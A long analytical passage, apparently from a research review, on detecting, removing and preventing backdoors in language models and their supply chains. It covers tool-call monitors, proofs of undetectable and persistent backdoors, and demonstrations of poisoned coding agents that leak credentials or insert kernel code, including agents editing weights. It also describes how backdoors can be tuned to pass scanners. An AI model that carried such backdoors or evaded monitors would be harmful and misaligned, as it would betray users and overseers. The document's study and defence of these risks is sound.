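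The monitor has two stages. A small classifier with 66 million parameters labels each tool call as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. A larger language model then checks each critical call against the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies it.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | False alarms | Average time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
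| Classifier, then a 2-billion-parameter model | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier, then GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

The test covered 10,007 calls, but every malicious one was the same upload command in a different conversation. The monitor caught them all, so the context did not confuse it, but this is little evidence that it would catch other attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, an agent that made 1,000 legitimate calls a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day, and a tired operator might begin to approve every flagged call.

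This approach doesn't need the weights, the trigger or a reference model, but it depends on the harm being an action that looks suspicious by itself or given the user's request. It could miss a backdoor that puts a subtle flaw into code the user asked for, because the agent would call the same tools as an agent without a backdoor.

A team with the weights can use the same kind of check before deployment by running the agent with more randomness than usual. In one 4-billion-parameter agent, this raised the rate of malicious calls on requests without the trigger from 0.3% to about 1.3%. Reinforcement learning that penalised these calls roughly halved the higher rate, so an attacker can make this test less effective.

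### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on the test's detection and false-alarm rates, and also on how common backdoors are, which nobody knows. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 models put through the scanner and then through further tests with the same error rates.

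| Stage | Backdoored | Clean | Share backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by one test | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 81 | about 250 | 24% |
| Flagged by three independent tests | 73 | about 12 | 85% |

After one test, about 98% of the flagged models are clean, because clean models greatly outnumber backdoored ones. If a second test is run on the flagged models, about a quarter of those it also flags are backdoored. However, the two tests together catch only 81% of backdoored models, compared with 90% for one test.

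The calculation assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes. If the second test also flagged half of the clean models flagged by the first, only about 3% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. This could easily happen if both tests tend to flag models that are easy to jailbreak. A comparison of weights and a check of tool calls have less in common, so agreement between them would be better evidence of a backdoor.

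Trying a recovered trigger on fresh prompts is a much stronger second test. If 0.1% of the wrongly flagged models had a string that passed this test, and the test confirmed 90% of real backdoors, about 94% of the confirmed models would be backdoored. To get near that false-alarm rate, the team would also have to try each string on clean models and discard any string that works as a general jailbreak.

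The same arithmetic shows why 13 clean models are too few to establish that a scanner's false-alarm rate is low enough. If 1 model in 1,000 is backdoored, a scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models needs a false-alarm rate below 0.09% for most of its flags to be correct. Demonstrating that rate would take more than 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. A team with a specific reason to suspect a model can accept a much higher rate. If the chance of a backdoor is already 10%, one flag from the scanner in the illustration raises it to 67%.

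If a model passes the scanner, the chance that it has a backdoor falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. But an attacker who can run the scanner may keep adjusting the backdoor until it passes. If the scanner flags models with such backdoors only 5% of the time, the same rate as for clean models, the chance stays at 1 in 1,000 after a pass.

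## What has been proved about detecting and removing backdoors

Experiments can't show whether attackers or defenders would eventually win, because each side can keep adapting to the other's methods. A proof can cover every possible test, including ones nobody has invented yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, as long as certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem.

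In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it. This change is the trigger, and the company can sell it to applicants.

### Undetectable backdoors

The definition involves an honest training procedure and the attacker's version of it. A tester receives a model from one of the two and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

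|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)|

is negligible. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter similar to the length of a key. A negligible difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power. The detection rate of any scanner would then practically equal its false-alarm rate, and a flag would tell the defender nothing.

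A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if testers cannot detect it by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. It is *white-box undetectable* if they cannot detect it even with a complete description of the model, including every weight.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can give any model a backdoor that is undetectable to testers who see only the model's inputs and outputs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and a checking component overrides the model's normal output if the signature is valid. Testers without the key can't produce a valid signature, so testing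 never triggers the override.

A tester who has the model's weights might notice the checking component and reject the model. But even this tester could not find an input that sets off the backdoor, so methods that search for a trigger would fail even when the backdoor is visible. Seeing other people's triggered inputs would not help the tester make new ones.

The white-box result is stronger but covers much simpler models. One of these, a *random Fourier features* classifier, computes

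sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …]

Honest training picks the lists of numbers g and the offsets b at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the weights w. The attacker instead picks each g so that its inner product with a secret list s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, and cos(2π × 3.6) is about −0.81. Because every term in the sum changes sign, the sum does too, which flips the classification.

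The attacker's choices of g look random to anyone who doesn't know s. Any efficient method for telling them apart from honest choices could also be used to solve problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption standards rely on the same kind of problem being hard. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ordinary neurons, under a different assumption, that certain hidden patterns in random data are hard to find.

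In the white-box construction, the attacker uses the agreed training data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who checked the data and the training code would still miss the backdoor. However, this backdoor is easier to steal, because anyone who sees an input both with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the trigger s.

### Persistence as a theorem

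Goldwasser and colleagues also asked whether a backdoor could survive further training. They call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of that loss is zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. They proved that any network can be converted into one that gives the same outputs and is persistent for every loss. The new network has one more layer and is about three times as large.

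The proof puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy can affect only that copy, and the other two still determine the majority. Small changes to the weights that compute the vote don't alter the majority either, so the slope of the output with respect to every weight is zero.

This result applies poorly to language models, because the vote works on outputs of exactly 0 or 1, whereas a language model produces probabilities. A downstream team would also soon notice that fine-tuning had taught the model nothing.

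The signature backdoor is more relevant because it can persist while the rest of the model learns. The checking component gives the same output for every input without a valid signature, so the gradient for its weights can vanish. This is an extreme case of the inactive neurons that researchers proposed to explain backdoors in image classifiers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors would survive gradient descent. So they have one backdoor that can survive fine-tuning and another that a team with the weights can't detect, but no proof that a single backdoor can do both.

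### Judging one input at a time

A defender may not need to decide whether a model has a backdoor. It may be enough to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this problem as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
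2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which. Each case has a probability of one half.

The defender can see the whole function it receives. The random choice of trigger matters because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger could make the two cases look identical.

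With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the *VC dimension* of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules "answer 1 if x is at least t" has a VC dimension of 1, because these rules can give a single number either label but can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0.

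The defender wins by predicting how a normal function would answer the suspicious input. The defender makes each prediction from a random sample of the received function's answers, and repeats this with many samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender concludes that the input is the trigger.

The samples have to be small enough that most contain none of the altered answers. If ε is one in a million, a sample can include about 200,000 inputs with at most a 20% chance that any of their answers were altered. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the proof then limits the defender's chance of losing to about 1.5%. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game, although harder to find by ordinary testing.

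The guarantee is weak for large neural networks. Their VC dimension grows with the number of parameters and can be in the billions, so the theorem would help only against a backdoor that changed far fewer than one answer in a billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

Christiano and colleagues therefore looked at defenders with limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in a class from examples, an efficient defence also exists for that class. Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender can count the questions used for an input and treat a high count as a sign of a backdoor. If the inputs are random yes-or-no values, the chance of following a particular path of 40 questions is about one in a trillion. A change that affects very few inputs must involve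 a long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to be on a long path in the original, so it is probably on one in the backdoored tree, where the defender can detect it.

For general computer programs of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists if two cryptographic assumptions hold, namely that one-way functions exist and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* does too. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it was made from. The proof takes a program whose answers look random to anyone without its key and reverses its answer to the trigger. Scrambling the program then hides where the change is. Even a defender who has both the program and the trigger can do barely better than guessing whether the answer was reversed.

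Christiano and colleagues think this construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, although trained networks may be obscure in less formal ways. They also point out that a defender who had the original key could easily find the trigger, so information about how someone built a function can make an otherwise impossible defence easy.

### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The paper builds on an older method for correcting unreliable programs.

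Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 37 + 45, a user can pick a random number, say 20, and ask the program for 37 + 20, then 45 − 20, then the sum of the two answers, 57 + 25. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, without the user having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

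An attacker would choose which inputs to corrupt, and could pick every sum that includes 37. The defender therefore needs a set of questions that each look like a random input but whose answers together determine the answer to the original question. A model that is accurate on average will usually answer each of these correctly, whichever inputs trigger the backdoor.

If the correct answers nearly follow a straight-line rule, a defender can estimate the answer at a suspicious input without trusting the model's answer there. Suppose the suspicious input is 4, and the model answers 4 for input 1 and 7 for input 2. The line through those points gives 13 for input 4. With many input variables, the method picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input and uses the model's answers at those points to extrapolate to it. It repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The method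 needs no labelled data, and the number of queries to the model doesn't depend on the number of variables. But small errors can grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

For polynomials of degree k in n variables, the method uses k + 1 points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor of about (nk²)ᵏ. With 100 variables and degree 3, that is more than 700 million, ignoring any constant factor, so the original model would have to be extremely accurate.

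A third method produces a whole clean model. It applies to functions, including shallow decision trees, that take yes-or-no inputs and are sums of a limited number of strong patterns. Any sufficiently accurate model of such a function must contain the same patterns, whether or not it has a backdoor. The defender uses the suspect model only to list these patterns, then estimates their weights from trusted data, so the attacker's choices have almost no influence on the result.

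All three methods require the defender to know that the task's correct answers have the right structure, and the proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known set. The suspect model only has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest amount of trusted data. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method can work efficiently for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting new labelled examples and starting again.

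Nobody has shown that language model tasks have a suitable structure. A defender would have to turn a request such as "fix this bug" into several ordinary-looking requests, unrelated to any trigger in the original, whose answers together give the fix. Paraphrasing the request isn't enough, because an attacker can make the backdoor respond to all the paraphrases. Averaging a classifier's answers over slightly altered inputs can work if the defender's alterations are larger than the attacker's, but here too an attacker who knows the size of the defender's alterations can design the backdoor to withstand them.

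### The gap between the theorems and language models

To prove that a backdoored model looks honest, researchers need an exact description of what honest models look like. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box theorem covers networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a pretrained model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the idea to modern image classifiers, where the weight-based defences it tested failed. It does not prove full white-box undetectability, and says that how to describe trained weights is an open problem.

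The theorem also assumes that the defender has no copy of the model from before the attack. A defender with the exact original weights could see that someone had changed them, even if the new weights looked natural on their own.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The result requires a first layer that compresses the input using fixed random weights, later layers that neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences, and inputs that are whole numbers. The attacker knows a secret change that can be added to any input while leaving the output almost the same. The attacker could use this to make a harmful input look like a harmless one, but not to make a model carry out a chosen command.

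Even a tester with unlimited computing power can hardly tell these networks from honest ones. Honest networks contain such pairs of inputs too, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing how to find them. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 has a weakness, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to manipulate the classifier, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power, even if it is undetectable.

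Other researchers have used obfuscation to extend undetectable backdoors to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this work as far from practical, partly because even the models without backdoors have to contain obfuscated programs.

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers used in training, but someone who only plants text on the web controls neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on what such an attacker can do when the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. In that case, poisoning can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, and if training on the poisoned examples does teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

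Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and half of the lists met the trigger rule. The rule depended on the number at a single secret position in one version, and on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers in the other, which is very hard to learn through ordinary training. The table shows accuracy with 10,000 triggered training examples. Guessing would give 50%.

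| Trigger rule | Attacker's model, new inputs | Defender's model, new inputs | Attacker's model, training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's model memorised many of its training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers. Backdoors based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics followed the same pattern as the easier rule, with the defender's accuracy always within two percentage points of the attacker's.

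The result concerns recovering a trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger, which a team might have after an incident but usually not when checking a newly downloaded model. If the backdoor came from pretraining, rerunning the attacker's procedure could also mean repeating the pretraining.

Kaneko tried to overcome the shortage of examples by using an existing search method to propose likely triggers and then labelling them by the backdoored model's responses. When the rule required one or two particular strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also started from the exact phrase the backdoor produced, which a downstream team would not normally know.

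## Preventing backdoors in the supply chain

Finding a backdoor in a finished model is hard, and proving that one is gone is harder. Developers and suppliers can instead try to keep backdoors out. This matters most when many organisations run models they didn't train, as a great many did by late 2026.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Two Republican chairs led the inquiry. The *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) lists the models' origins, data and training among its subjects. The case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Smalley (2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

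Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US-based servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one assistant handles roughly 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. At that volume, a trigger found in one in a million conversations would appear about every 12 days. Running the model on American servers can keep customers' messages away from the original developer, but it wouldn't remove a backdoor, because the backdoor would be in the model's weights.

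The committees see the spread of these models as a deliberate Chinese strategy. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, gave a less political account in December 2025. It also found that Chinese open-weight models had caught up with or overtaken their rivals in capability and adoption, but described a wide range of developers competing to make efficient, adaptable models.

### Demonstrations with open models

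Several security researchers showed in 2026 how cheaply someone can tamper with an open model. In July, Katie Paxton-Fear trained one to write vulnerable code. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that this took about an hour and cost under $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that ten training examples were enough, and that the model also produced the flaw in unfamiliar subject areas. Antipov calls this a backdoor but mentions no trigger. If there was none, a routine security review of the code the model writes would have a good chance of catching the flaw.

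In October, ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* described how the security company backdoored a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent handled ordinary requests correctly, but sent the project's credentials to an outside server when a trigger appeared. The whole experiment cost less than $50.

| Model | Poisoned training examples | ASR |
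|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 15 of 1,500 | 75–98% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 75 of 1,500 | 99–100% |
| 7 billion parameters | 125 of 625 | 100% |

ProjectDiscovery says the larger model needed more examples because its task was harder, with eleven tools to choose from instead of two. The company also sees these small numbers as support for the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow. But the results suggest that this number depends on the task. The 7-billion-parameter results come from 50 prompts with the trigger and 50 without, so a true attack success rate of 93% would be consistent with the perfect score.

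In another demonstration, the supplier's nationality made no difference. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted the same backdoor in five models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, using about $30 of computing. The trigger was the project the user was working on. When the models fixed security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, they also inserted a harmless extra line. They did this on all 613 kernel prompts and on none of the 328 others.

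Most of the kernel prompts (463) involved code that was not in the training data, but they came from only four files, so they were less varied than their number suggests. Mada tested the models without any further training, so the perfect scores don't show how much of the backdoor would survive a customer's fine-tuning.

Attackers may not need training data. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports on experiments in which Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 backdoored models that process images and text. The agents changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, which would be about 9,000 numbers in a model with 3 billion parameters. Each backdoor cost less than $30.

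### Real attacks and disputed cases

There is much less evidence of real attacks. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) said in July that there was "no public evidence" of deliberate poisoning in widely used open-source models. This is only mildly reassuring, because it also argues that nobody can reliably detect such poisoning.

Attackers have uploaded malicious model files. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the software company JFrog, which found malicious code in the files of 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Microsoft distinguishes such malware, which can run as soon as someone loads the model, from a backdoor in the weights. Ordinary malware scanners are the first line of defence against malicious code, but a learned backdoor is just a set of numbers, with no malicious program for those scanners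 to find.

Mada also mentions PoisonGPT, a model that spread false information, as an attack that has "already happened in the wild", but its makers uploaded it to a public site as a demonstration.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, is a more difficult case. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests, but in about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This looks like a backdoor triggered by a political topic, but CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had planted it, and suggested that training the model to follow official Chinese positions might have caused this by accident. The change was also far smaller than in the demonstrations, where the trigger took the target behaviour from almost never to almost always.

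A Tibetan organisation would have reason to avoid the model whatever the cause. But the cause matters for prevention, because access controls and signatures can stop an intruder but can't prevent a side effect of the developer's own training.

### Controls on training data

A developer can record where each document came from, when it arrived and what happened to it afterwards. The record can include a *hash*, a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content does. NIST's taxonomy of attacks recommends that publishers of web datasets list hashes so that anyone who downloads the pages later can check that the content hasn't changed. This check stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its pages, but not one who poisoned a page before the publisher recorded its hash.

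Records also help after an attack. If a developer learns that a source was poisoned, it can use the records to find the models trained on that source and retrain them without it.

Filtering can make poisoning harder. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the training set, a filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents would force the attacker to publish about 2,500, and one that removes 99% would raise this to about 25,000. But an attacker who knows how the filter works can write documents that it accepts, and would then need to publish only about 250.

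Hu and colleagues used poisoned documents that covered about 10,000 topics in styles such as forum answers and software manuals, so a search for repeated wording would find little in their prose. But every document had to associate the trigger with the attacker's web address, so a developer could look for an obscure address that recurs in thousands of unrelated documents. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code might leave no such clue.

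Developers can also limit how much text comes from any one source. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a limit of 0.001% per website would allow 2.6 million tokens from each. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the corpus, as in Hu and colleagues' main experiments, would have to control at least 100 websites. But 250 documents of the average length used in the gibberish experiments contain only about 420,000 tokens, so a single website could supply them without approaching the limit.

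Fine-tuning data is easier to protect because there is much less of it. One person could read ProjectDiscovery's 625 examples in a few days. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both make coding agents run an attacker's code, so a team has to protect the weights as well.

### Access to training

Access controls limit who can add data, start a training run or replace a saved model. A developer can require a second person to approve each change and keep a log that neither person can edit. It can also record a hash of every checkpoint when it is saved, then hash the file again before the next stage begins and compare the two. If an intruder edited 9,000 weights between stages, nobody would notice by looking at the weights, but the hashes would no longer match.

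These controls don't protect against poisoned data that the developer has approved. They also depend on the honesty of the people who run them. A lone employee may find it hard to get past a second reviewer, but a company that wants to backdoor its own model can approve every step.

### What a signature proves

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, change it, and publish it under a similar name. A *digital signature* lets a downloader check that the files are the ones the publisher signed.

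The publisher first calculates a hash for each file and combines them into a list. It then makes the signature from a hash of the list and a secret number, the *private key*. Downloaders use a matching *public key* to check the signature. In a toy version, the publisher announces the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret:

1. The list of files has a hash of 2.
2. The publisher calculates 2⁷ = 128 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The signature is 29.
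3. A downloader calculates 29³ = 24,389 and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 2, which matches the hash.

If someone changes a file so that its hash becomes 5, the downloader's calculation still gives 2, and the mismatch reveals the change. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

OpenSSF, an open-source security group, released a standard tool for signing models in 2025. If downloaders get the public key from a source they trust, signing stops the attack that Kurita and colleagues imagined, in which a stranger pretends to host a copy of a well-known model. Signing fails if the attacker steals the private key, and it doesn't protect downloaders who don't check the signature.

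A valid signature does not show that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. If poisoned web text gave a model a backdoor during pretraining, the developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored weights. ProjectDiscovery could also have signed its own backdoored model, and the signature would have been valid.

The signature has to cover the *chat template* as well as the weights. This small file arranges the user's messages and other text into the format a model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in this file, which an attacker can plant without changing the weights. If the publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can replace the template without invalidating the signature.

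Identical model files can behave differently on different processors. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that behaved normally on an NVIDIA processor but ran a command on an Apple one. Processors round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculations can affect the result. For example, if a processor keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when it adds from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. CertiK trained the model so that a difference of this kind determined whether it misbehaved. The files have the same hash on both machines, so a signature check can't tell the two cases apart.

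Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. A downstream team that wants others to be able to verify where its model came from has to sign its own version and record which signed model it started from.

### Attested training and trusted checkpoints

An *attested* training run produces signed evidence of how a model was made. The training computers record hashes of the data, the code, the starting weights and the final weights. Special hardware can hold the signing key, which makes it difficult for an administrator to forge the record. If the final weights of each stage match the starting weights of the next, a customer can trace the model back through its training.

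flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that this kind of evidence matters more than the ability to reverse-engineer a model, because the problem is whether someone has tampered with it. Semgrep's article ends up in much the same place. It cites Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software, that secretly added a backdoor to what it produced. Reviewing the source code wouldn't have revealed the backdoor, so users also had to trust the tools that built the software.

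Attestation would expose a swapped checkpoint or an undeclared round of training, but not poison in the declared data, because the record of training on that data would be accurate. Attestation would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor by tampering with those numbers alone.

An auditor could check a developer's records by repeating some of the training. Olmo 3's developers put its cost at $2.75 million. If they had saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating the training between two of them would cost about $27,500. If someone had tampered with only one of these segments, an auditor who repeated one at random would have a 1% chance of picking it. Repeating ten would raise the chance to 10% and the cost to about $275,000. Rounding differences make an exact match unlikely on different hardware,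 so the auditor would have to accept small discrepancies. An attacker might be able to hide a change among them.

Developers can also save a checkpoint before each risky step, such as adding data from a new supplier. If they later find that the step introduced a backdoor, they can return to the checkpoint and retrain without that step. The checkpoint can also serve as a reference model for the comparison methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested.

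A checkpoint is only useful in this way if it was saved before the attack. If the attacker poisoned the model during pretraining, a checkpoint saved just before fine-tuning already contains the backdoor. Comparing that checkpoint with the fine-tuned model would show what fine-tuning changed, but those changes might not include the backdoor.

### Choosing a supplier

The House committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would reduce the risk that a foreign government orders a developer to plant a backdoor. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that widespread adoption of these models creates security risks even if Beijing does nothing, because it gives Chinese intelligence more systems to attack.

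But a ban based on origin wouldn't stop the attacks in the demonstrations. Mada backdoored American and Canadian models as easily as Chinese ones, and anyone could do the same and upload the result. Harabor and colleagues note that users have downloaded some abliterated models millions of times. These are often modified versions of well-known models, and a buyer who checks only where the original came from would overlook the person who changed it last.

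A model's origin can also be hard to establish. The committees point out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They therefore recommend an *AI bill of materials*, which lists the models and other components in a product. Trend Micro considers the equivalent lists for software poorly suited to finding learned backdoors. A list can still be valuable after someone else finds a backdoor, since companies could see at once whether they use the affected model.

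The best supplier for a cautious team is probably one that publishes its data, code and checkpoints and lets outsiders examine them. Semgrep calls for independent auditors to do this, as in ordinary software security. Few leading developers are this open, so a team may have to choose between the best model and the one it can check most thoroughly.

### Guidance and law

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and several foreign partners gave broadly similar advice on data in *AI Data Security*. They recommended reliable sources, records of origin, hashes, digital signatures and access controls, but companies are not required to follow this guidance. The House report also cites a September 2026 advisory from the three US agencies, but Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes a different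 problem, in which Chinese companies copy the abilities of American models by querying them on a large scale.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against data poisoning and *model poisoning*, which the Act describes as the manipulation of pre-trained components. This covers a company that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's backdoored model. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough, and a regulator would find it difficult to set a standard without reliable tests for backdoors.

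High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside the category. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### The case for putting prevention first

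Before release, a developer can look for a backdoor by searching the training data, reading the logs and comparing checkpoints, whereas a customer with only the weights has to look for an unknown trigger. Semgrep contrasts model weights with ordinary software, which experts can take apart to work out what it does.

Preventing one backdoor can also protect many users. In 2025, an attack called Shai-Hulud compromised a handful of popular software packages and reached thousands of projects that used them, according to WiredGov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026). A backdoor in a popular base model could spread the same way, though some of the copies would have new names. The House committees estimate that replacing such models could take months.

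False alarms also do less harm at this stage. If a filter wrongly discards 1% of a pretraining corpus, the developer loses some harmless text and can usually collect more. False alarms from a model scanner can make a team reject many usable models for every real backdoor the scanner finds.

These measures don't help when the supplier is the attacker. A dishonest developer can publish false records, sign a backdoored model and hide the poisoned data. Independent audits could make that harder, but the customer then has to trust the auditor. Customers also can't require anything of an anonymous person who uploads a modified model.

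Even honest developers may do too little to prevent backdoors, because much of the harm falls on their customers. Those customers may not insist on better protection. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert whom Smalley interviewed, expects companies to put low initial cost ahead of security.

Better prevention would also change which backdoors remain. Suppose outsiders try to backdoor 90 models and suppliers backdoor 10 of their own. If developers stop 90% of the outsiders' attempts and none of the suppliers', 9 backdoors from outsiders and 10 from suppliers remain, so the suppliers' share rises from 10% to over half. Because suppliers control all of training, the remaining backdoors would on average be harder to detect.

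The evidence therefore supports spending first on data and access controls at the developer, where each improvement protects every later user, but not relying on those controls alone. Detection is still the main protection against a dishonest supplier, even though such a supplier is also the attacker best able to defeat it.

### What a team with only the weights can do

A downstream team can begin by reducing the number of people it has to trust. It can download the model from the original publisher, check the signature if there is one, and scan the files for malware. If the team needs a modified version, it can often make the changes itself. Abliteration, for example, takes little compute, so a team that wants an abliterated model for security research doesn't have to download one from a stranger.

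It should also read the chat template, which is short enough for a person to check. A file format that stores only numbers prevents code from running when someone loads the weights, but it does not protect against a learned backdoor.

Tests are most useful when they resemble the team's real work. Mada recommends testing in the contexts that an attacker would most want to target. A bank's test prompts could include its own name, internal project names and usual file paths. These tests have an advantage over a general scanner when the trigger occurs naturally in the team's own systems. The company whose file paths set off the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent would probably have seen the attacker's command within a few realistic requests, if someone had been checking. The same tests would almost certainly miss a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary string.

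The team should run these tests on the hardware and software it will use in production, because CertiK's model would have passed on one machine and failed on the other. The team should also repeat the tests after fine-tuning. If the model includes a LoRA adapter, the team can also run an adapter scanner, such as the two-stage method in CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026).

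Limiting what the model can do may be the most dependable protection, since it works even when no one knows the trigger. A coding agent that has no access to passwords can't leak them. A team can run the agent on an isolated machine, require approval for risky commands and block connections to unknown addresses.

A strict list of permitted addresses would have stopped only part of ProjectDiscovery's attack. The model fetched its instructions from a page on a popular code-hosting site that many companies allow, and whoever controlled the page could change the instructions at any time. The stolen credentials then went to a different server, which the list would have blocked. If the attacker had sent them through an approved service instead, the team would have had to notice the unusual upload.
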